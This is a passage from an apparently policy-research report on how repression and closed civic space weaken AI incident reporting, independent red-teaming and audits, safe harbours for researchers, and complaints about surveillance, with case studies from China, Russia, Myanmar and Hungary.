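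In this comparison, closed civic space does the least damage to correcting individual errors and the most to discovering their common cause. The comparison assumes that courts and officials follow the written rules, which may be generous for the Chinese route. It is also generous to the EU, because if the woman's agency had bought the model before December 2027 and left it unaltered, she could not use the second and fifth steps under the AI Act until August 2030. She would have to rely on general data protection law instead.

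### The case for combining reports

Wei and Heim argue for using several reporting channels at once, since each one misses something. They compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and healthcare, and found that eight had systems beyond independent databases like those AI mostly relies on.

Additional reporting channels can bring in incidents and details that the main one misses. One cited study estimated that the authorities received reports of 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent that someone else had made. In a hospital emergency department, staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers found some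 that staff had not reported.

For AI, a mixed system would combine compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports. Compulsory reports can reveal harms that appear only in a company's logs, such as a security breach that no user notices, but they miss anything that falls outside the legal definition of a reportable incident or that the company has not noticed. Voluntary reports from engineers and other staff can capture near misses, which the EU's definition leaves out. Citizen reports can reveal effects that are visible only in people's lives, such as a stopped payment, but people must know or guess that AI was involved.

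Wei and Heim advise against having a single office collect all three. An engineer is unlikely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine the company for it, so systems that aim both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible are rare. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, for example a confidential one for industry staff, like those of the American aviation authority, and another through which citizens' reports can lead to audits. The American authority runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, technicians, flight attendants and others. The drawback of separate systems is that the offices must share what they learn. The EU already has several channels, but no one has a mandate to put the reports together.

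A more serious difficulty for closed countries is that the parts support one another. A company's decision to report depends partly on whether someone else would expose it. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company €1 million in lost business, and that the fine for concealing it is €10 million. If researchers, users or journalists would expose a concealed incident four times in ten, concealment costs the company €4 million on average, and it does better to report. If they would expose it only one time in fifty, the expected cost is €200,000, and it does better to stay silent. (These figures are invented.)

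A government that makes reporting compulsory to make up for a silenced public may therefore receive fewer honest reports than an open country with the same law. It could raise the fine, but in this example the fine would have to exceed €50 million before reporting became cheaper than concealment. Otherwise, the government would need inspectors who could find what companies conceal. When the company is state-owned or the deployer is a ministry, even a very large fine may not deter concealment, because the government would be paying itself.

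## Outside testing of AI systems by independent researchers

Companies have more reason to report an incident if they expect someone else to expose it. Independent researchers can create that expectation because they look for faults before anyone complains. To do this, they need access to the system and must be able to publish what they find without losing their accounts or being sued.

### What red-teamers and auditors do

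In external red-teaming, people who do not work for an AI system's developer test it for harmful behaviour. They may ask a chatbot for things it should refuse, or check whether an AI agent leaks its user's private data. An audit is more structured. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as comparing a product's behaviour with clearly stated expectations, standards or claims.

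Both begin with access, which may mean an ordinary user's account, a version of the model without its safeguards, or the developer's internal records. The testers then decide what counts as a failure. "Is there bias?" is too vague to answer, so Raji and colleagues suggest tying the question to existing law, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the American Fair Housing Act. The testers run their cases, record the failures and check that they can reproduce them. They tell the developer first, so that it has time to make repairs, and eventually the public. Careful testers also test again later. Repeated audits showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

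Outsiders can also show official testers what to look for. The American standards agency NIST had tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, which found that accuracy varied with skin colour and sex. NIST began to measure such differences only afterwards, and in 2019 it reported that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

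### Who pays for a test and who may publish it

Tests that a developer or a government commissions are patrols, while unsolicited tests are alarms, because an outsider finds the fault and reports it to someone who can act.

Whoever commissions a test can usually decide what the testers examine and what the public learns. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. According to Raji and colleagues, the auditors reviewed documents about only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue handled the publicity itself, and readers of the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so an unfavourable finding was unlikely to embarrass the company.

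Who pays auditors can also affect what they report. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund, rather than the audited firm, paid them. The trial also assigned auditors to firms at random, so payment may not explain the whole improvement. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them.

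Commissioned testers get better access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers on safety, reports that the longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside tester before release lasted between two and three weeks, and that the deepest access included versions without the usual safeguards. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the results, and some testers, including the British and American government institutes, have no financial ties to it. But the testers need OpenAI's approval to publish what they find before release, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its own report on the model. Once the model is public, they can test the public version and publish without approval. A test's potential to embarrass a developer therefore depends more on who controls publication than on who paid for the test, and developers rarely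 give up that control in a contract.

The table shows where the nine developers stood on outside testing in mid-2026. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bug bounty, which offers rewards for reporting certain safety faults.

| Developer | Outside tests before release | Control over publication | Bounties for AI faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | British government institute | Testers may publish after company review | Invited testers, under non-disclosure agreements |
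| OpenAI | Government and private testers | Company must approve pre-release findings | Some safety faults; biological risks under non-disclosure agreements |
| Google DeepMind | Private testers | Company publishes its own summary | Some AI faults; tester decides when to publish, after notice |
| Meta | Private testers | Not stated | Privacy and security faults only |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Security faults only; model behaviour excluded |
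| Z.ai | None | None to publish | No public programme found |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None mentioned | Not stated | No public programme found |

None of the nine mentioned hiring independent experts to verify its own tests for dangerous capabilities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found little third-party involvement in developers' evaluations. The index's average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, but the index had added new questions and companies, so the fall may overstate how much transparency declined.

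Civic space alone does not explain the table, since one of the four developers without a known bounty, Mistral, is French. The other three are Chinese. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral also publish the weights of many of their models, so a researcher can download a model and test it without an account that the developer could suspend.

Some new laws reduce developers' control over what the public learns. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer will still choose and pay the auditor, but it may not tie the fee to the audit's outcome. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor will check whether the developer has met its legal duties concerning its safety framework, which is a much narrower question than whether its models have harmed anyone.

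### What an unsolicited tester needs

Researchers who test AI systems without an invitation need access to the system, protection from prosecution and account bans, somewhere to publish, and someone who has to respond. Outsiders can rarely get into a government's own systems, so unsolicited testing mostly covers products the public can use, such as chatbots.

Independent researchers can easily lose access even to a chatbot. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined seven developers' policies and found that their terms of service prohibited much independent testing. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarised existing pictures, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in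 subscriptions. Fear of suspension led some researchers to choose milder tests over more dangerous ones, or to study text instead of images.

These accounts come from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who withheld most details to protect the people involved. The accounts do not show how common suspensions were, and they leave out anyone who was too worried to start testing.

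Longpre and colleagues propose that developers offer researchers a safe harbour made up of two promises. The legal promise is not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under the developer's published rules. The technical promise is not to penalise researchers' accounts and to reinstate any that are suspended by mistake. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

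In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still lose protection. None of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection, according to a policy brief that Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published on the paper. But after reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety.

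*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers can make these promises without waiting for a law. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also agree to support researchers whom a third party sues, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside research more tightly.

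Most AI companies offer less than these two. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 36 per cent of 264 AI vendors had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Of the 48 vendors whose disclosure policies mentioned AI flaws, 67 per cent included a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18 per cent of the other 120 that had a policy or contact address. In total, about 54 vendors, or roughly one in five, had such a clause, and some of those clauses may cover only conventional security research.

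A researcher who finds a flaw must then work out where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Nine allowed public disclosure, but only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Many of the researchers consulted for the paper did not know which channels existed. The paper also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even though one flaw can affect several companies' models.

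Longpre and colleagues built a common form that has six required fields and does not ask for the reporter's identity. It saves researchers work by letting them send one report to several developers and databases, but a developer can still ignore the report. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

### Why developers restrict testing

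Developers worry most about misuse. A researcher who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon looks the same as a criminal who does. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, so criminals gain nothing from it. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court has time to look at the evidence, but a weaker one for account bans, which developers have to decide on quickly.

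One proposal is to let universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers in advance, or to give suspended researchers an independent appeal. Vouching would help people at well-known institutions most. Researchers already had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its access programmes. More people could use an appeal, but their research would stop while they waited.

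Publishing a flaw can also help attackers. OpenAI asks applicants to its biological-risk bounty for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires those it accepts to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable when the details could help someone make a weapon, but an agreement that covers every finding also prevents the public from learning how often the safeguards failed, which would be much less dangerous to reveal.

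The privacy objection is easier to answer. A test may expose another user's conversations, but the usual rules already require a researcher who finds such data to stop, report it and delete any copies.

Developers also want to avoid reports that they cannot verify or act on. Piao and colleagues found that only 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) accepted reports about them. One in seven of the policies that mentioned hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) accepted reports about those. Eight vendors said that such problems had too little demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected and five that the results were hard to reproduce. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

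OpenAI's public safety bounty shows how a developer can screen out weak reports. It excludes jailbreaks, and it accepts reports of attacks that hijack a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold suits deliberate attacks, which are of little use to a criminal unless they work reliably. A developer that applied the same threshold to bad advice would reject a report that a chatbot told one patient in a hundred to stop taking essential medicine.

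Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned harmful content. The exclusions may make sense for a security team, whose job is to fix software flaws. A few companies, including Google, have a separate channel for reporting harmful content. Where there is none, a researcher with good evidence of a common harm may have no one to send it to except a journalist.

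### The law in the United States, Europe and China

American law gives companies several ways to threaten researchers. They can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over unauthorised access to a computer, and under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act over bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent a company from suing, and HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Testing an AI system for racist answers, for instance, may not count as security research.

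Companies have used such threats. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups. Public bodies can do the same. In 2021 the state of Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had pointed out a security flaw in a state website.

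Independent researchers are not reliably safer in Europe. Instagram threatened legal action against AlgorithmWatch, a German group studying its algorithm. Raji and colleagues also criticise the EU's Digital Services Act for reserving privileged access to platform data for academic researchers, leaving out journalists and campaign groups. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models, signatories agree to let independent experts test them. A signatory can skip this testing if it has shown that its model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it cannot find suitable experts after reasonable efforts.

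China regulates the disclosure of flaws more directly. Since September 2021, companies have had to report security vulnerabilities in their hardware or software to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. They must also keep a channel open for reports from outsiders. More than a third of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample had no such channel. On paper, then, a Chinese researcher is more likely to find someone obliged to receive a report.

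Publishing is much harder. Researchers are not allowed to reveal a vulnerability before the company has a fix, unless the authorities have assessed the case. They may not exaggerate the danger or publish details of vulnerabilities in systems that an operator is using. During major national events, they need the consent of the Ministry of Public Security to publish anything about a vulnerability. They may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also expects to be told about vulnerabilities promptly. In December 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had told the foreign maintainers of Log4j, a widely used software product, about a serious flaw but had not promptly told the ministry.

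The 2021 rules do not mention AI models. They would presumably cover a flaw in a chatbot service that let intruders read users' conversations, but probably not a model that gives racist answers or wrongly rejects benefit claims, because neither is a security vulnerability in the ordinary sense. A Chinese researcher who finds that a benefits model is biased therefore probably has no duty under these rules to keep quiet. China's later rules on generative AI and cybersecurity incidents let users complain and require companies to report some problems, but they contain no safe harbour for researchers who disclose such findings.

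The American and Chinese rules put different stages of testing at risk. In the United States, a company may stop the research or make it expensive, but a researcher who finishes can usually publish, and the company's threat may become news. In China, the state may learn of a security flaw within two days and have it repaired without the public hearing of it. That could work well for a flaw the state wants to fix. But if the flaw is in the state's own system, publication may be the only way to put pressure on officials, and the rules restrict publication most tightly for systems in use.

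### Languages with few testers

A chatbot that works well in English may give harmful or wrong answers in Burmese. Longpre and colleagues (2024) cite an unsolicited test, led by Zheng-Xin Yong of Brown University in the United States, which found that a leading model's safeguards were less reliable in languages with little training data. Outsiders can detect a general weakness like this, but they need fluent speakers to tell whether an answer repeats a local slur, misstates a country's law or recommends a medicine that nobody there can buy.

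In 2018 Reuters reported that Facebook's translation software had turned a Burmese post calling for the killing of Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow. A local tester who could read both languages would have seen the error at once. Facebook switched off Burmese translation after the report. Journalists could still work in Myanmar then, though at considerable risk. Since the military coup of 2021, a local reporter would find it much harder to publish such a test.

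The number of testers who can read a language makes a large difference. Suppose that a harmful fault appears in one language only, and that each tester who reads it has a 5 per cent chance of finding the fault in a year. With 100 such testers, the chance that at least one of them finds it is more than 99 per cent. With two it is about 10 per cent, and if one of them stops for fear of arrest, it falls to 5. (These numbers are invented, and they treat the testers as working independently.)

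Nobody seems to count AI testers by language, but they appear to be concentrated in rich, open countries. The 49 experts Longpre and colleagues consulted for their reporting form came mainly from North American and European organisations. Piao and colleagues found that 38 per cent of the policies that mention AI flaws restrict who may take part, often by country. Google's bounty is open to almost anyone but excludes sanctioned territories. Iran, Cuba and North Korea are under broad American sanctions and have closed civic space, so a tester there could be at risk from the government and ineligible for a developer's reward.

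Closed civic space is only one reason that some languages get little outside testing. Many African and Indian languages have few testers even where people can publish freely, while Mandarin and Russian have enormous amounts of training data and many speakers abroad. A developer could find more of its system's faults in Zulu by hiring Zulu speakers in South Africa. Hiring Burmese speakers in Myanmar would also help, but they would need a way to report anonymously.

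## How repression stops complaints, reporting and research

How repression affects AI oversight depends largely on who causes the harm. If a tester in Myanmar finds that a foreign chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Burmese, the military government has no particular reason to hide it. But the same tester could go to prison for publishing a finding that the army's face recognition cameras pick out the wrong people at checkpoints.

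### Companies, local officials and central governments

Suppose a company in a closed country sells an investment app whose "AI adviser" reports made-up returns, and 5,000 people lose their savings. The central government usually wants to know about such a fraud, because it did not order it and gains nothing from it, and because the ruined savers may gather outside a government building. It may be less interested if a minister's family owns the company or if the company also supplies software to the police.

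Local officials can cause harms that the central government did not want. In 2022 several rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan froze their customers' deposits, and many customers planned to travel there to protest. China was then controlling movement with health codes, an automated phone system that rated each person's infection risk green, yellow or red. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how local officials reportedly kept depositors from travelling by turning their codes red. The misuse caused an outcry on Chinese social media. Within weeks, the Communist Party's discipline commission in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five of the people responsible.

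So outside complaints worked in one of the world's most closed countries, at least against the misuse of the codes. When depositors did gather in Zhengzhou that July, though, their protest ended in violence. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the central government judges local officials partly by how well they prevent protests and petitions. The officials in Henan were not simply defying Beijing, since they pursued that goal at the expense of another, public trust in the health codes.

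Sometimes the central government causes the harm deliberately. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of an arrested protester. The police identified him with the help of the metro's face recognition cameras, and a court fined him. The system had worked as intended, so a complaint to a Russian authority would have revealed no fault to correct. Glukhin went to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court.

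Victims often cannot tell who caused the harm they suffered. A claimant who is wrongly refused a benefit does not know whether the software company made a mistake, the county office chose too strict a setting or the ministry ordered the cuts. If complaining about the ministry is dangerous, the claimant may keep quiet even when the company was at fault and the ministry would have welcomed the complaint.

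### What each instrument stops

Governments use general instruments against critics, and these also suppress reports of AI harms. They rarely target such reports in particular. The table matches the main instruments to the filters between a harm and a public record. The last column gives the likely effect on a report that the central government would welcome, such as one about the fraudulent app. These effects are reasoned guesses, since nobody has measured them.

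| Instrument | What it mainly stops | Effect on reports about a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Jailing journalists | Disclosure | Large if the same reporters or outlets covered companies |
| Foreign-agent and funding laws | Attribution and recording | Large, because groups that compare cases lose their staff |
| False-news and secrecy offences | Recording and disclosure | Small, unless the company has official protectors |
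| Internet shutdowns | Disclosure and capture | As large as for any other report, but temporary |
| Reprisals against complainants | Disclosure by victims | Small, if people know that the subject is safe |
| Self-censorship | Any stage at which somebody has to speak | Depends on how clear the limits are |

The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), an American organisation, counts the journalists in prison on 1 December each year. CPJ's *Journalist jailings imperil a free press worldwide* (2026) gives a total of 330 for 2025, the third highest since the count began in 1992, after a record 384 in 2024. Nearly a third of the 330 had reportedly been mistreated, and a fifth had reportedly been tortured or beaten. Covering politics was more likely to lead to prison than covering human rights, corruption or war, according to CPJ's *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison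 conditions pervasive*. This suggests that governments mainly punish reporting about themselves, but there may simply be more political reporters.

The number of journalists in prison is a poor measure of how much reporting a country has lost. A count taken on a single day in December misses people such as Mario Guevara, whom the United States detained for months in 2025 and deported before the count. More importantly, the number can be low because a government has already closed every independent newsroom and there are few reporters left to jail.

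Foreign-agent laws typically make organisations that receive money from abroad register with the state, label what they publish and undergo extra inspections. Some governments treat accepting the money as a crime. CPJ reports that 61 per cent of jailed journalists faced "anti-state" charges, a category that includes accepting funds from a foreign government as well as terrorism. A Hungarian bill of May 2025 would have let the government defund and dissolve any organisation it designated a threat to national sovereignty, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Hungary* (2026). Such laws do the most damage to slow, expensive work, such as comparing refusal letters from many households.

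In 2025, at least 66 countries adopted or proposed laws that limit civic freedoms, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *People Power Under Attack 2025* (2025).

False-news offences are a particular problem for people who report AI harms, because their evidence is usually statistical and incomplete. Since 2022 Turkey has punished spreading false information about security, public order or public health with up to three years in prison. If a reporter has forty cases and writes that a ministry's model has wrongly refused thousands of people, that figure is an estimate, and only the ministry has the data to check it. Secrecy laws keep that data from reporters. China's revised law on state secrets, in force since May 2024, also covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could harm an agency's work if released. An agency could easily argue that its fraud model's error rate is a work secret.

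*Emboldened Offenders, Endangered Communities*, a report by the digital rights organisation Access Now (2025), records 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries during 2024. A shutdown of a few days hardly matters for a harm that continues for years, such as a faulty welfare algorithm. It matters more when police use faulty face recognition to round up demonstrators, because witnesses cannot send out pictures in time for anyone to help.

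Victims themselves can face reprisals. The most common violation that the CIVICUS Monitor recorded in 2025 was the detention of protesters, in at least 82 countries. Reprisals do not always involve the police, however. Officials in Henan punished depositors by turning the health codes on their phones red, before most of them had complained to anybody in person.

Most of these instruments also suppress information that the government did not mean to suppress. When a government closes a newspaper over its political coverage, the consumer column disappears too, along with any report on the investment app. Even a government that wants to hear about dishonest companies loses some of that information. The narrower reading of the main claim, that alarms fail only for harms that embarrass the state, can therefore hold only if people have some other way to tell the government about dishonest companies.

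### People who keep quiet because they expect reprisals

People who decide not to complain usually leave no record, so researchers have to measure self-censorship indirectly. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, did this with list experiments on support for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads several harmless statements and says how many it agrees with, but not which ones. The other group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as that the respondent supports the party. A single answer seldom reveals a respondent's opinion of the party, but researchers can estimate the share who support it from the difference between the two groups' averages. If the first group agreed with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5,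 estimated support would be 60 per cent.

When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party. In the list experiments, which conceal individual answers, support was between 50 and 70 per cent. At least one in five respondents therefore seems to have given the safe answer when asked directly. The experiments also suggest that fear of repression keeps about 40 per cent of Chinese citizens from protesting against the regime.

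That 40 per cent is a share of all citizens, including those with no grievance. Very few people in China join such protests, so fear may well stop nearly everyone who would otherwise go. But Carter and colleagues asked about the party itself, one of the most dangerous subjects, and someone who has lost money to an app probably feels much freer to say so. The results are a reasonable guide to how people respond to harms the central government causes, but they probably overstate the fear of complaining about a company.

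Self-censorship weakens active inspections as well as oversight that relies on complaints. For example, if a ministry surveyed benefit claimants about its new software, many of those harmed by it would say they were satisfied.

### The loss of foreign money

Cuts to US foreign aid caused some of the silence since 2025. In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and by July it had closed USAID, the agency that distributed much of it. Reporters Without Borders (2025), in *Trump's foreign aid freeze throws journalism around the world into chaos*, reported that the freeze put in doubt more than $268 million that Congress had set aside for independent media and the free flow of information. A Belarusian news site in exile can lose its reporters because of such cuts, even if the Belarusian government does nothing new.

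The cuts probably do the most damage in countries where the law lets journalists and campaign groups work but local businesses are too poor, or too afraid of officials, to support them. They depend most on foreign money there. Where a government already bans foreign funding, there was little to cut, and in rich, open countries local readers and donors can pay.

The cuts also make repression harder to measure, because lost grants can reduce the number of recorded AI incidents in the same year that a government closes newspapers. Comparing records of state and private harms would help here too, since a group that can no longer pay its investigators will miss cases of both kinds.

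### Closure within democracies

Civic space also closes gradually in countries that hold free elections. *Civic Space Update* (2026), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), compares CIVICUS Monitor ratings for the 27 member states. In 2020 the Monitor rated 13 of them open, 13 narrowed and one obstructed. By 2025 it rated 12 open, 10 narrowed and five obstructed. The Monitor downgraded France, Germany and Italy to obstructed in 2025.

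All three had restricted demonstrations, many of them in support of Palestinians. Italy also made it a crime for protesters to block a road with their bodies, with a sentence of up to two years in prison if several people do it together. Spying on reporters is a more direct threat to AI oversight. In June 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed that someone had used the spyware Graphite to attack an Italian journalist's phone, but did not identify the attacker. A civil servant who knows about a faulty model may hesitate to call a reporter whose phone could be compromised.

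### Face recognition at banned marches in Hungary

Hungary shows what happens to complaints when an EU government uses an AI system against its critics. In March 2025 parliament, then controlled by Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, let the police ban events that depict or promote homosexuality or gender change. The ban relied on a 2021 law that kept such content from minors. The *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), which Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee wrote for the United Nations, describes the penalties. People who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to €500, and organisers risked a year in prison. Covering one's face at any demonstration could also lead to a year in prison, so people who hid from the cameras risked a heavier penalty than those who only attended.

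Hungarian police had used face recognition in criminal investigations since 2015 and, since 2024, for petty offences punishable by imprisonment. The 2025 law extended it to all petty offences, including jaywalking. The police send a picture, which may come from a street camera or their own recording of a march, to a central system. The system converts the face into a numerical template, compares it with those in a national register and returns the five closest matches. The police may choose a suspect from them. At least four of the five matches must be wrong, unless the register contains several pictures of the same person.

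Whether this was legal under the EU's AI Act depended on how quickly the police identified people. The Act bans the police from identifying people in public in real time, except in a few serious cases such as a search for victims of grave crimes. Identifying them afterwards falls only under the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that the European Commission said its view would depend on whether the Hungarian police used real-time or later identification. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* argues that a short delay makes no difference if the police can still identify people during the march, since the Act counts such systems as real-time.

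Between March and July 2025 the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked all the main authorities involved how the system worked. They refused to disclose details including its accuracy and its processing speed, and the legal question depended on that speed. Police bodies replied that they kept no statistics on wrong identifications, although ministerial rules required statistics on petty offence cases. In July the group complained about these refusals to the data protection authority.

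More than 40 organisations also asked the European Commission to investigate, according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, a page by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, called Hungary the "first big test" of the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), three groups asked the Commission to open proceedings against Hungary, days before a banned Pride march in Pécs. Observers later reported face recognition vans at both that march and the one in Budapest. A year after the law passed, ECNL wrote that Hungary's use of face recognition "remains unchallenged".

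Complaints about the ban itself were more successful, though slow. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026), by a federation of LGBTI organisations, lists five police bans on the same planned march within five weeks. The supreme court overturned three, but each time the police issued a new one. The last came on the day of the march, 28 June 2025. Budapest's city council went ahead with its own Pride event that day, and the police brought no cases against people who attended. In early 2026 prosecutors charged the mayor of Budapest and the organiser of the Pécs march.

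In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law violated EU law, nearly five years after the Commission began proceedings over it. Orbán had lost an election the same month. After the ruling, prosecutors dropped both cases (Czene 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). In June the police allowed Budapest Pride, although the ban was still law. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, told Czene that the police had apparently followed the prime minister's wishes in 2025 and changed course because the government had changed.

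On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law. Human rights advocates welcomed the vote but still saw important gaps, according to *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026). The rules that allowed biometric surveillance of Pride were still in force in June 2026 (Kárpáti, *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok*). Hürriyet Daily News' report on the October vote, *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026), mentions no change to the surveillance rules.

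Hungarian groups could investigate, publish and sue throughout. The complaints about face recognition failed because the authorities at home did not want to hear them and the Commission did not take up the AI question in time. The court ruling and the election removed the most threatening use of the system, but as a by-product of a dispute about something else. In a fully closed country, the groups could not have asked their questions in public, and they would have had no higher court or election to help them.

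### How AI surveillance raises the cost of complaining

Police once had to stop people and check their papers to identify them, but with face recognition they can film a march and look up the faces later. They can also use cameras to find out who visits a newspaper or a lawyer's office. Anyone who expects to be identified this way has to weigh possible punishment before complaining.

The Budapest march suggests that the deterrent has limits. Despite the threat of fines and cameras, about 200,000 people attended according to DW (2026), 300,000 according to ILGA-Europe and up to 400,000 according to the organisers. Large numbers protected them. Suppose the police can process 5,000 fines of €500 after an event. If 250,000 people march, each has a 2 per cent chance of a fine, an expected cost of €10. If 10,000 march, as in Pécs, the expected cost is €250. If 5,000 or fewer march, everyone can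 expect to pay the full €500. (The police's capacity is invented.)

Complaints about AI systems rarely come from large crowds. A few dozen claimants outside a welfare office, or an engineer who meets a journalist, are in much the same position as Glukhin, who protested alone on the Moscow metro. Surveillance is therefore likely to deter reports of AI harms more than it deters mass protest.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such systems also burden the rulers who use them. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, and choosing one creates what they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold flags many innocent people, who become resentful and take up the security services' time, while a high one misses real opponents.

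The problem is severe because real opponents are rare. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are genuine threats. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. If the government raised the threshold until the system flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, false alarms would fall to about 100, but the system might miss half the threats.

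Anastasopoulos and Lian do not expect better AI to solve this. Citizens learn what the system looks for and evade it by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials also distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance. A government may then swing between extremes. China enforced its Covid restrictions rigidly for nearly three years, abandoned most of them in December 2022 after protests in several cities, and still pursued some of the protesters.

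They add that much of the power of surveillance is a "panopticon bluff", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People censor themselves because they believe the system sees everything. When it visibly fails, as in Henan, their fear can turn into anger. Iran installed cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but women continued to defy it. Nor did the cameras prevent enormous protests in January 2026, which the government put down with live ammunition.

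A more accurate system would change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can. A system that flagged one innocent person in 100,000 and found nine of the ten threats would raise only about ten false alarms. Language models could also do some of the checking that human analysts now do. Adaptation by citizens and distortion by officials are stronger reasons to expect the dilemma to last, because neither depends on the quality of the software.

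Even so, the dilemma gives little protection to someone who wants to report an AI harm. It arises when a government searches a whole population for unknown opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects. People who sign a petition, request documents or stand outside a ministry have already made themselves visible, so the government does not have to search for them.

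When citizens are afraid to voice grievances and local officials hide their failures, a government can collect more data every year and still understand less about its country. It may not mind missing complaints about how it treats protesters, but it also misses complaints about corrupt officials and dishonest companies, which it would often like to receive.

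## Why some authoritarian governments keep complaint channels, and what these catch

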